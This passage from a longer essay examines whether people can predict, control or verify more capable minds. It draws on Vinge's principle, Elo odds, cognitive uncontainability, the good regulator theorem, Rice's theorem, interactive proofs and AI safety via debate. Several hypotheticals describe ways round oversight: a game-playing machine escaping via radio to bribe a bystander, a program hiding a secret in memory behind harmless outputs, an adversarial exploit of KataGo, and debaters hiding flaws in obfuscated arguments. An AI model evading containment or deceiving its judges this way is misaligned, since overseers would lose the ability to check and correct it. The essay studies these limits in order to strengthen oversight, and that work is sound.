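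Deutsch expects the technology that speeds up artificial minds to speed up human thought too. If people do this by using faster computers, they will get the answers without having done the thinking. It could also mean adding hardware to the brain. One contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* accepts that a gradually enlarged version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubts that this later self could explain it to him as he is now. He compares this to explaining to his kindergarten self how group theory bears on semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but would have had no idea why he was doing it.

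Nagel wouldn't count the enlarged person as an exception to his view. Edward reads "us" in Nagel's argument as covering only people whose faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. So Nagel and Deutsch disagree partly about who counts as "us".

### Running a procedure and understanding it

Universality guarantees at most that a person could carry out the steps of another mind's thinking. In the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass Chinese characters in to him, he looks them up and copies out the characters the book prescribes, and the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the man, the book and the paper together understand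 Chinese. Both sides agree that the man himself doesn't, so on either view a person could carry out the steps of a greater mind's thinking without understanding it.

A person who worked through a superior mind's computation by hand might therefore learn only the result. Deutsch can accept this, since he distinguishes running programs from explaining things. But then the argument that one computer can imitate any other doesn't show that people can understand whatever another mind understands.

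Einstein's pencil seems different from the rule book. A contributor to the same discussion suggests that this is because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. A person can reason with the bracket procedure in the same way. Nobody can picture brackets nested a thousand deep, but someone who has tried the procedure on a few strings can see why it works, notice a slip, and adapt it to strings that mix round and square brackets. Someone who plays through a 290-move win from an endgame database, however, learns nothing he can use in the next game. Paper extends what a person can work out, but it adds to what he understands only when the work has an explanation short enough to hold in his head.

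## The view that a stronger mind's results can be foreseen though its actions cannot

Several writers on artificial intelligence think people could often predict what a more capable mind would achieve even if they couldn't follow its steps, just as a chess grandmaster can predict the result of an endgame database's play without following its moves. If so, people can know something useful about a stronger mind without reproducing its thinking.

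### A character more intelligent than the author

The idea comes from a difficulty in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes his account. (Arbital was an online reference site, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge decided that authors should keep such characters offstage, or show them only when they are children, disguised or senile.

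Yudkowsky restated the lesson as a rule that a character can't be much more intelligent than its author, because the author would have to be that intelligent to know what the character would think. Authors can cheat a little by planting the means of escape several chapters before the hero needs it, setting only puzzles that the hero can solve, and decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven noticed that a character can also solve in seconds what took the author months, so great speed is easier to write than great intelligence. But these tricks work only because the author controls the story, and nobody has that kind of control over a real opponent.

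Vinge applied the lesson to the real future too. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule applies to real minds, but he thinks people can still say something about them.

### Why nobody can predict every move

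His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play that move himself, and so play as well as Deep Blue. It follows that anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that this includes the programmers, who had to give up foreseeing the machine's moves in order to build one that played better than they did.

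This rule is called *Vinge's principle*, and Arbital's page *Vinge's Principle* sets two conditions for it. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, and the person must predict without a machine's help. A reader objected below the page that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program by hand. In principle that is right, since a person can carry out the steps of any computation. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its work.

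In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the argument into a short proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof shows only that no person can predict every decision. Some decisions may be the same at different levels of ability, as when chess players of very different strength recapture the same pawn, and Yampolskiy agrees that people may still predict better than chance.

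The argument also doesn't apply to results. Someone can know that Deep Blue will win without knowing any good moves, so this knowledge doesn't make them as good as Deep Blue, and no contradiction follows. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being less sure of a mind's actions but more sure of their outcome.

### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player's expected score in a game is

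E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a player rated 800 points below the opponent, *d* is −800, so E = 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 0.01 points a game. Even if all of that came from draws, the stronger player would win about 98 games in every 100.

A weaker chess player can be 98 per cent sure that a stronger opponent will win, even though he can predict hardly anything about the course of the game. The opponent has 20 legal first moves, and if the weaker player has no idea which one the opponent will choose, he can give each a probability of 5 per cent. If there were 20 legal moves at every turn, his chance of predicting forty in a row would be about one in 10⁵².

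The formula uses no knowledge of chess, because ratings depend only on past results. Every 400-point difference in rating multiplies the odds by ten. If an engine is 400 points above a master, and the master is 400 points above a club player, the odds against the club player are 100 to 1, and he can work this out without playing the engine. Plato's patient had to compare the doctor's forecasts with his own experience, but a rating lets a person use other people's experience as well. The formula assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to the next, which is usually true in chess.

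### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show that someone can give every move 5 per cent and still expect to lose without contradicting himself. Before each move, the observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities.

At any single turn, the observer expects the same moves from both machines. But he expects to lose to Deep Blue, and he has a good chance against RandomBlue. If he spreads his guesses evenly over the legal moves, RandomBlue moves at random, and a child could beat it. Even if he guesses fairly well and gives outright blunders a total probability of only 2 per cent at each turn, the chance that RandomBlue makes at least one in forty moves is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent.

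The 5 per cent reflects the observer's ignorance, not any such randomness in Deep Blue. With unlimited computing power, he could work out where every sequence of moves leads, so his beliefs about the moves would determine his belief about the result. Without that power, he has to base his belief about the result on something else, such as Deep Blue's record.

A surprising move also has opposite meanings from the two machines. Suppose the observer sees a move that gives away the queen. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a brilliant sacrifice and a 99 per cent chance that it is a blunder. Suppose also that Deep Blue always plays such a move when it is brilliant, and plays it only once in 10,000 times when it is a blunder. If Deep Blue then plays it, the probability that it is brilliant becomes

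0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

RandomBlue plays the move about 1 per cent of the time whether or not the move is brilliant, so the probability that it is brilliant stays at 1 per cent. The observer should be alarmed if Deep Blue offers its queen and pleased if RandomBlue does.

The observer needs to know some chess for this to work, since someone who gives every move a 5 per cent chance has no reason to find one more surprising than another. RandomBlue also gets stronger as the observer does. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* has an earlier version of the argument. In the comments, one reader proposed a machine that draws its moves from Kasparov's guesses about his own play. That reader thought the machine would be extremely strong, while another expected it to lose to Kasparov because of occasional mistakes.

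AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised professional Go players in the same way. In comments on the Future of Life Institute's website, Yudkowsky recalled that professionals took some of its moves for mistakes because they expected a strong player to build a visible lead early. AlphaGo chose moves for their chance of winning, however small the lead. Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is that if AlphaGo doesn't play the move you think is best, either your move was worse than you thought or AlphaGo's was better.

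### What the forecast depends on

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident enough that it will reach the airport that he gets in. To have this confidence, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. He doesn't have to know the city himself, though he does need a rough idea of what cars and roads are.

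A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that the same is true of coins, which aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a large number will come up heads. This is a fair objection to treating unpredictable steps with a predictable total as a *test* of intelligence. But the forecasts about the coins and the friend have different grounds, as an interruption shows. If somebody turns over 200 of the heads among 1,000 tossed coins, nothing restores the total, whereas if a road is closed, the friend takes another one and still reaches the airport.

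To forecast what a stronger mind will bring about, an observer needs to know its goal and the rules of the domain it acts in, and to have evidence of its skill. Chess meets these needs unusually well because its rules define both winning and how the pieces can move, and the players' records are public.

### When nobody knows the goal

Outside games, the goal is often the hardest of these to know. Arbital offers a partial reply on Yudkowsky's side, arguing that people who found a huge alien machine might recognize the work of very capable minds even if they couldn't tell what the machine was for. Hard metal pipes would suggest that something needed to keep its shape, and superconducting cables that something needed to carry electricity efficiently. Many different goals call for the same means, such as energy, a tendency that AI theorists call *instrumental convergence*. People might therefore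 predict that the machine will keep collecting energy, even if they couldn't say what it will ultimately use it for.

This reply depends on how much physics the observer knows. Someone from the eleventh century would take the cables for cold rope. The reply also supports forecasts only about means, whereas the horse's question is what the man ultimately wants.

Arbital also suggests inferring a mind's goal from its past results. If one short description covers everything the mind has brought about so far, that description may state its goal, and similar results should follow. But several goals can fit the same record. A man who has fed his horse regularly for ten years might be someone who would never sell it, or someone who will sell it as soon as he needs the money.

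Even when the goal is known, the forecast covers only the result that the observer has named. Yudkowsky can expect his friend to get him to the airport without knowing whether the friend will hit a cyclist on the way. Yampolskiy similarly says that there are endlessly many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. Chess makes such forecasts look more informative than they usually are, because a chess game has almost no side effects.

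### Options the observer never listed

A stronger mind may also do something that the observer didn't know was possible. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a mind *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if the observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in his head and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a top chess program is uncontainable within the game but containable in the room where it is played, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

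That depends on the machine acting only within the game. At tic-tac-toe, a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds an exception, a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the player. The player knew all the rules of tic-tac-toe, but those rules didn't cover everything the machine could do.

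Yudkowsky uses the term *strong* uncontainability for cases where the observer would not recognise the winning option even if he saw it in advance. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they couldn't have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because they didn't know the facts that explain why it does. They could still have predicted that people with far more knowledge would have cool houses, and confirmed it by standing in one.

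Overlooking some of a capable mind's options weakens some forecasts much more than others. If the observer knows the mind's goal, extra options generally make the mind more likely to reach it, so an observer who has missed some can still predict that Deep Blue will win. But the forecast that a lock will hold such a mind is safe only if the observer has thought of every way out.

People can still rule some things out where they know a domain well. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that chemists know enough to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to exclude possible futures. Ruling things out is much less secure in human psychology, since people keep finding surprising ways to influence each other. Some things people confidently rule out will probably turn out to be possible,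 because people in the tenth century could not have imagined what people would do in the twentieth.

Yudkowsky also notes that a mind can be unpredictable without being superior. A program may search possibilities that people rarely consider and still do worse than people would. RandomBlue is as hard to predict as Deep Blue, so failing to predict a mind is not evidence that it is more capable.

### Ants that try to direct humans

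In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes options that an observer would lack the concepts to understand, even afterwards. He can't give an example that no human could think of, so he imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them.

In one story, the ants have made humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. So the humans breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Some ants die when the humans spear an anteater too late. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them, because they can't conceive of an anteater farm.

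These ants know the humans' goal because they chose it, and they have plenty of evidence of human skill. They make the obvious prediction that humans will kill anteaters, and it comes true every day. The prediction does them little good because they don't know the domain, and in particular don't know that anyone can produce more anteaters on purpose. This seems more worrying than a failed prediction, since an ant that checked its predictions would find them highly accurate.

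The ants could try to forbid whatever they can't follow. In another story, humans are allowed to do only things that ants recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies die. In a third story, humans are allowed only to give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. A weaker mind that accepts only actions it can foresee may therefore lose most of the help a stronger mind could give.

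Conitzer assumes a gap this large without arguing that AI must create one. He also considers a milder case, in which machines surpass people in every subject, but only to slightly beyond the level a gifted person could reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that progress will stop there, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. He finds it more realistic that a system will be vastly superior in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and still inferior in others. This also better fits the mixture of strengths and gaps that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect.

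The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of deference, and the distinction helps show which forecasts would still hold despite a gap in concepts. He imagines millions of digital minds, each filling a 50-floor building, studying the world together for a thousand years. *Concrete deference* means expecting them to answer questions people already ask, such as which drugs treat a cancer. *Sublime deference* means expecting them to think about things nobody today can conceive of, and to drop some of today's questions.

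Carlsmith gives the example of people in 1500, who might have expected us to know the best techniques of exorcism. They would have been right that later generations would know more but wrong about the result, because most of those who knew more stopped believing in demons. He thinks people should defer in both ways, since many present concepts are good and better-informed minds would probably keep them. If he is right, the safest forecasts are about things like whether a patient has a fever or who has won a game of chess. A forecast that a stronger mind will discover the true theory of consciousness is riskier, even if the mind is as capable as anyone hopes.

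### An amateur's win at Go

Evidence of skill can also mislead. In February 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program of superhuman strength. He played without computer help, but he exploited a weakness that another program had found. If KataGo had been only 800 rating points stronger than him, the chess formula would have put his chance of winning at least 14 games at about one in 10²⁷.

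The formula goes wrong here because a rating summarises games against opponents who play more or less normally. Pelrine did not, so KataGo's record was little help in predicting how it would do against him. Yudkowsky's rule about surprising moves would also have failed, because a spectator who assumed that a superhuman program's odd moves must be good would have trusted KataGo's losing moves.

The weakness proved hard to remove. In research published in 2024, a team that included Pelrine tested three kinds of defence for Go programs. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attacking programs beat all three. An ordinary club player should still expect to lose to KataGo. But someone who relies on a strong system to withstand a determined opponent needs evidence from games against such opponents, not just a long record of beating everyone else.

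The four positions disagree on points that proofs and experiments can partly settle. According to Vinge's principle, predicting all of a mind's choices requires being as capable as that mind, but Yudkowsky denies that this is necessary to know anything at all about it. Yampolskiy, however, has argued that a smaller mind can never fully understand a larger one. In his forecasts, Yudkowsky also assumes that weaker minds can recognise stronger ones, while a strict Protagorean would say that nobody is closer to the truth than anyone else. McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether people could learn every concept that a stronger mind has. If people can't, it matters a great deal whether they can still check its answers, as a reader can sometimes check a proof he could never have found.

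## Must a reasoner match what it reasons about? Results from computation theory

According to Vinge's principle, nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do. Several theorems seem to extend this well beyond chess by showing that whatever controls, predicts or judges a system must match it in some way. That would limit people's ability to deal with a more capable mind. Other theorems, however, show that a very weak reasoner can check the claims of an immensely powerful one. These results don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions.

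### Controlling a system with more moves than its keeper

The *law of requisite variety*, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956, sets a limit on control. Suppose a disturbance can be any whole number from 0 to 8, and a regulator can subtract 0, 1 or 2 from it to keep the result as constant as possible. The regulator can turn 0, 1 and 2 into 0, but it can only bring 3, 4 and 5 to 3, and 6, 7 and 8 to 6. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. By the same rule, a keeper with ten responses to a mind with a million possible moves would face at least 100,000 different outcomes.

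The law assumes that if the regulator sticks to one response, different disturbances always have different outcomes. This is true if the outcome is the disturbance minus the response, but it isn't true in every case. A fence, for example, is a single response that keeps a horse in a field wherever the horse wants to go. Anyone who has to control a more capable mind will therefore look for responses that work like fences, though, as with locks, it is hard to know whether one has found one.

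In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby made a more famous claim, that a regulator must contain a model of whatever it regulates. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come from various angles, the hunter responds, and the two together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. Their proof has three steps:

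1. Suppose that the hunter sometimes responds in one way and sometimes in another to the same flight of the bird, with different outcomes. Shifting the odds towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the outcomes more uniform, so he wasn't regulating as well as possible.
2. The best regulator therefore never mixes responses that have different outcomes. If it mixes responses that have the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them and do equally well.
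3. That leaves exactly one response for each event in the system. Conant and Ashby call this rule, which assigns a response to each event, a model of the system.

Calling such a rule a "model" is generous. *General agents contain world models* (2025) objects that the theorem shows only that the regulator must act deterministically, which is poor evidence that it has a model of anything. The fence is an example, since it responds to every event in the same way. By the entropy measure, a hunter who misses every bird is also a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby noted that their result covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and that others may be equally successful without being models.

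Other writers criticize the theorem more strongly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to many artificial creatures that perform tasks with apparently no model. A contributor to *fixing the good regulator theorem*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, cites mathematician John Baez, who doubts that the original paper proves its intended result. The contributor suspects that people trusted the paper's confident title and 1,317 citations.

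*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent able to pursue goals flexibly must have learned to predict how its environment develops. This is a better reason for pessimism, since steering a more capable mind towards many different ends would presumably require knowing a good deal about how it works. Only confining it may not require that much knowledge.

### A machine that does the opposite

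Prediction has a limit that is easier to prove. Suppose a lamp has a sensor that reads a forecast of whether the lamp will be lit. It lights up if the forecast is "dark" and stays dark if the forecast is "lit", so any forecast shown to the lamp will be wrong. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a *diagonal argument*.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) applies the same trick to programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such predictor, a second program can run it and print the opposite of its prediction. Suppose the predictor chooses whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and chooses 0 when the counts are level. It first predicts 0, so its opponent prints 1. It then predicts 1, so the opponent prints 0. The counts are level again and the cycle repeats. The opponent therefore prints 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor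 gets every symbol wrong even though the pattern is very simple.

Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much. The opponent can work out which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and print that one, so each guess has at most a 50% chance of being right.

The argument applies only if the opponent can read the forecast or run the predictor itself. It does not apply if the forecaster seals his forecast in an envelope and the lamp cannot compute what he wrote. The argument also does not depend on which side is more capable. The lamp is far simpler than the person it defeats, and a person could defeat a far more capable mind in the same way, by asking what it expects him to do and then doing something else. A bystander who can read the forecast, however, knows exactly what the lamp will do.

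So every predictor gets some sequence wrong, but it doesn't follow that there is one sequence they all get wrong. The argument from the horse has a similar flaw, because it goes from one thing the horse can't know to everything.

### How complex a predictor has to be

Legg then asked how complex a good predictor must be. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Legg counted a predictor as having *learned* a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes, however much time, memory and data it needed.

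He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The proof uses the contrary program, which is only slightly longer than the predictor because it adds only an instruction to reverse each guess. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 binary digits to write down and the extra instruction takes 50. The contrary sequence then has a complexity of at most 1,050, and the predictor never learns it. So no predictor of that length can learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,050.

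Because this result is about learning every such sequence, it doesn't show that a simpler mind can never predict a more complex one. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning is. A program that looks for repetition can learn an endlessly repeating string of a billion random digits. But Legg also proved that some individual sequences are as hard to learn as they are complex, so whether a simple predictor can succeed depends on the sequence. The result doesn't establish whether a more capable mind would produce sequences that a simple predictor could learn.

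Complexity in this sense also differs from capability, because it measures a program's length and ignores how fast it runs. Deep Blue's program was presumably much shorter than a full description of a human brain. People couldn't predict its moves because they had no time to carry out its calculations, so Legg's theorem, which allows unlimited time, doesn't explain why they failed.

Legg showed that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a level of predictive power above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor is that powerful. But people rarely recognise experts by proof. Plato's patient, for example, did it by comparing forecasts with what happened.

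### Judging a machine from its program

Reading a machine's program, rather than predicting its behaviour, is not a sure way to work out what sort of machine it is. In 1936 Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. His reasoning is close to that of the lamp. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the result, running for ever if the procedure predicts that it will stop and stopping if the procedure predicts that it will run for ever.

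The same is true of many other questions. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any program will ever print "checkmate". To find out whether program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "checkmate". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the procedure would also answer the question that Turing proved unanswerable. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. If some programs have a trait and others lack it, and the trait depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the trait.

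In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning of this kind to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, or whether it will harm people. Fox disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), because he thinks these traits don't depend on outputs alone. He doubts that we would call a version of ChatGPT equally intelligent if it gave the same replies but took a year over each one. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on speed, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Similarly, a program might write a secret to its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs match those of a safe program, but anyone watching its memory can read the secret.

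Fox concludes only that the question is open. Some traits that involve a program's inner workings are undecidable too, and he expects containment to be one of them. His reply also doesn't help much if someone is worried about outputs, such as whether a machine will ever give a particular order. That person can get an answer by adding a deadline, since running a program on a particular input for a million steps, somewhere safe, shows whether it gives the order in that time.

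All these theorems are about procedures that must work for *every* program. As Fox points out, they leave open whether someone can judge a particular program. The tape machine that checks brackets is an easy case. We can see without a general procedure that it always stops, because each round crosses out another bracket and any string has only finitely many.

Other programs are much harder to judge, even some short, simple ones. One starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that the program stops for every starting number, but nobody has succeeded.

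People who build or buy machines can take advantage of the difference by accepting only programs whose behaviour somebody has proved. Undecidability doesn't make this impossible, although the restriction will exclude some good programs and may exclude all of the most capable ones. Wolpert's conclusion that people won't be able to work out what networks of AI systems will do needs the same qualification, because it may be true of many networks but false of the ones people choose to allow.

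### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, by a method that didn't reveal its factors. They remained unknown until 1903, when the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk at which, according to a well-known story, he didn't speak. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied two other numbers beside it, got the same result and sat down:

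193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Cole reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Trying each prime number in turn would have meant testing more than ten million before reaching the smaller factor. Checking his answer takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. The audience could do this without knowing how he had found the factors, trusting him, or being nearly as good at mathematics.

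A method takes *polynomial time*, which computer scientists treat as fast, if the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

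The advantage may also apply to only one of the two answers. Anyone can show that a round trip through thirty cities can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres by producing such a trip. Showing that none exists requires ruling out every possible trip, and nobody knows a form of short evidence that always does this. An endgame database's 290-move win has the same problem, because the claim is that no defence works.

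### Questioning a stronger mind in secret

A conversation can sometimes settle such a claim when a written proof would be too long. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names, but it is less clear how to show that they aren't.

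Consider two graphs with six points each:

- Graph A has the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1, which form a ring.
- Graph B has the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4, which form two triangles.

Suppose that the verifier has only the lists and can't see the difference. This would be quite realistic if the graphs had thousands of points. An all-powerful prover, whom the verifier doesn't trust, claims that they are not isomorphic. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to test this in the 1980s:

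1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the new list of lines.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.

She might send 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–6. The prover notices that 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, as do 2, 3 and 5, and correctly answers B. If the graphs really are different, he can answer correctly every time.

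If the prover is lying, and B is only A with its points renamed, a random renaming of A is as likely to produce any given list as a random renaming of B. The list therefore carries no information about the coin, and however powerful the prover is, he has a one in two chance of answering correctly. His chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The verifier never has to compare the graphs. She needs only a coin and a way to shuffle the names, as long as the prover can't see how the coin lands. Someone to whom two wines taste identical can use the same method by flipping a coin to choose one, pouring it out of sight, and asking a taster to name it. After twenty correct answers, the pourer should believe that the wines differ in a way he can't taste, provided he gave the taster no other clue, such as a warmer glass.

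This partly answers Wolpert's worry about his dog, which cannot know that there are ideas it lacks. The verifier learns that someone else can detect a difference she can't. She doesn't learn what the difference is, so she has checked the claim without understanding it. The dog couldn't do even this, because it would have to think of the test.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several others, established how far such conversations can go. He proved that a fast verifier who can toss coins and question an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can settle exactly those questions that a computer could answer, given unlimited time, using memory of at most some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. These questions include who wins a game such as Go with perfect play, if the number of moves is suitably limited.

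The method turns the question into claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*³ + 2*x* + 1, and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials whose highest power is at most 10 can agree for at most ten values of *x*. If the prover offers a false polynomial and the verifier checks it at a value picked at random from a million, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 100,000. The full proof repeats this step many times. In principle, a grandmaster with a computer could question an all-powerful prover this way and become almost certain that a long endgame is a win, but this would not help him understand why.

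### Two strong debaters and a weak judge

Questioning an adviser with polynomials is impractical for everyday matters such as holiday plans. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed instead that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

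One of their examples is about counting prime numbers, and it works even with small numbers. Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six:

1. She has to say how many there are in each half. She says four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second figure is false and picks that half.
2. She divides it again and claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second group.
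3. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob picks the second pair.
4. She has to claim that either 14 or 15 is prime, and chooses 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, so Bob always has a false count to challenge. The judge only adds up small numbers and tests one of them at the end. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below a trillion would take about 40 rounds. Irving and colleagues extended this reasoning to show that debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE. Shamir's theorem covers the same class, so adding a second debater doesn't let the judge settle more questions. But she no longer has to design secret tests, because Bob looks for the flaw.

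In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which the judge reads very little. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's location, its result and its two inputs. For a calculation of about a million steps, she reads 23 binary digits. They also prove that if a debate of reasonable length can settle a question, some debate can settle it with roughly this little reading.

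These proofs assume perfect debaters, but real ones have limited time. In the 2018 version, an honest debater might have to do an exponential amount of work to find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the liar does exponentially more. These rules also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original method for checking simulations did not. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could judge at any point. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

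Without that requirement, a liar can use an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that nobody can locate. In 1876, Lucas knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 wasn't prime, but he couldn't name a factor. Suppose that Alice claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Lucas knows that she is wrong about at least one of them, but he can't say which, so he would probably lose the debate although he is right. A computer can now factorise that number easily, but the trick still works with numbers hundreds of digits long. Arguments of this kind also turned up in early experiments with debate.

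*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice has to pick a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose both know that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which. Bob then gives each range a one-in-ten chance. Whichever range Alice picks, his estimate will most likely be off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about a hundredth. She earns rewards in proportion to his errors, so hiding the flaw gains her very little. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

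The new rules can also make an honest Alice lose, since Bob can attack a true argument by slightly doubting each part. She is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion. But in a chain of a hundred steps that must all be right, a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

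When an argument is unstable, the judge rejects it, whether it is true or false. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but long chains of reasoning, as in much of mathematics, are unstable in this way. Alice can still win if she finds a stable argument for the same conclusion, but sometimes there won't be one. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original main theorem, which used a faulty definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) has since improved the rules for the same class of problems. It also proves that no other rules can do better if they use human judgements only as answers to questions, without examining how people reach them. This suggests that cleverer rules of the same kind won't remove the restriction to stable arguments.

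### Putting the question

All of these methods need an exactly stated question. The verifier had complete lists of lines, and the judge could apply the definition of "prime" to 15. Fox makes the same point about judging programs. Before anyone can ask whether a machine is safe or moral, they need a definition of the trait precise enough for a machine to use, and he thinks nobody has one yet.

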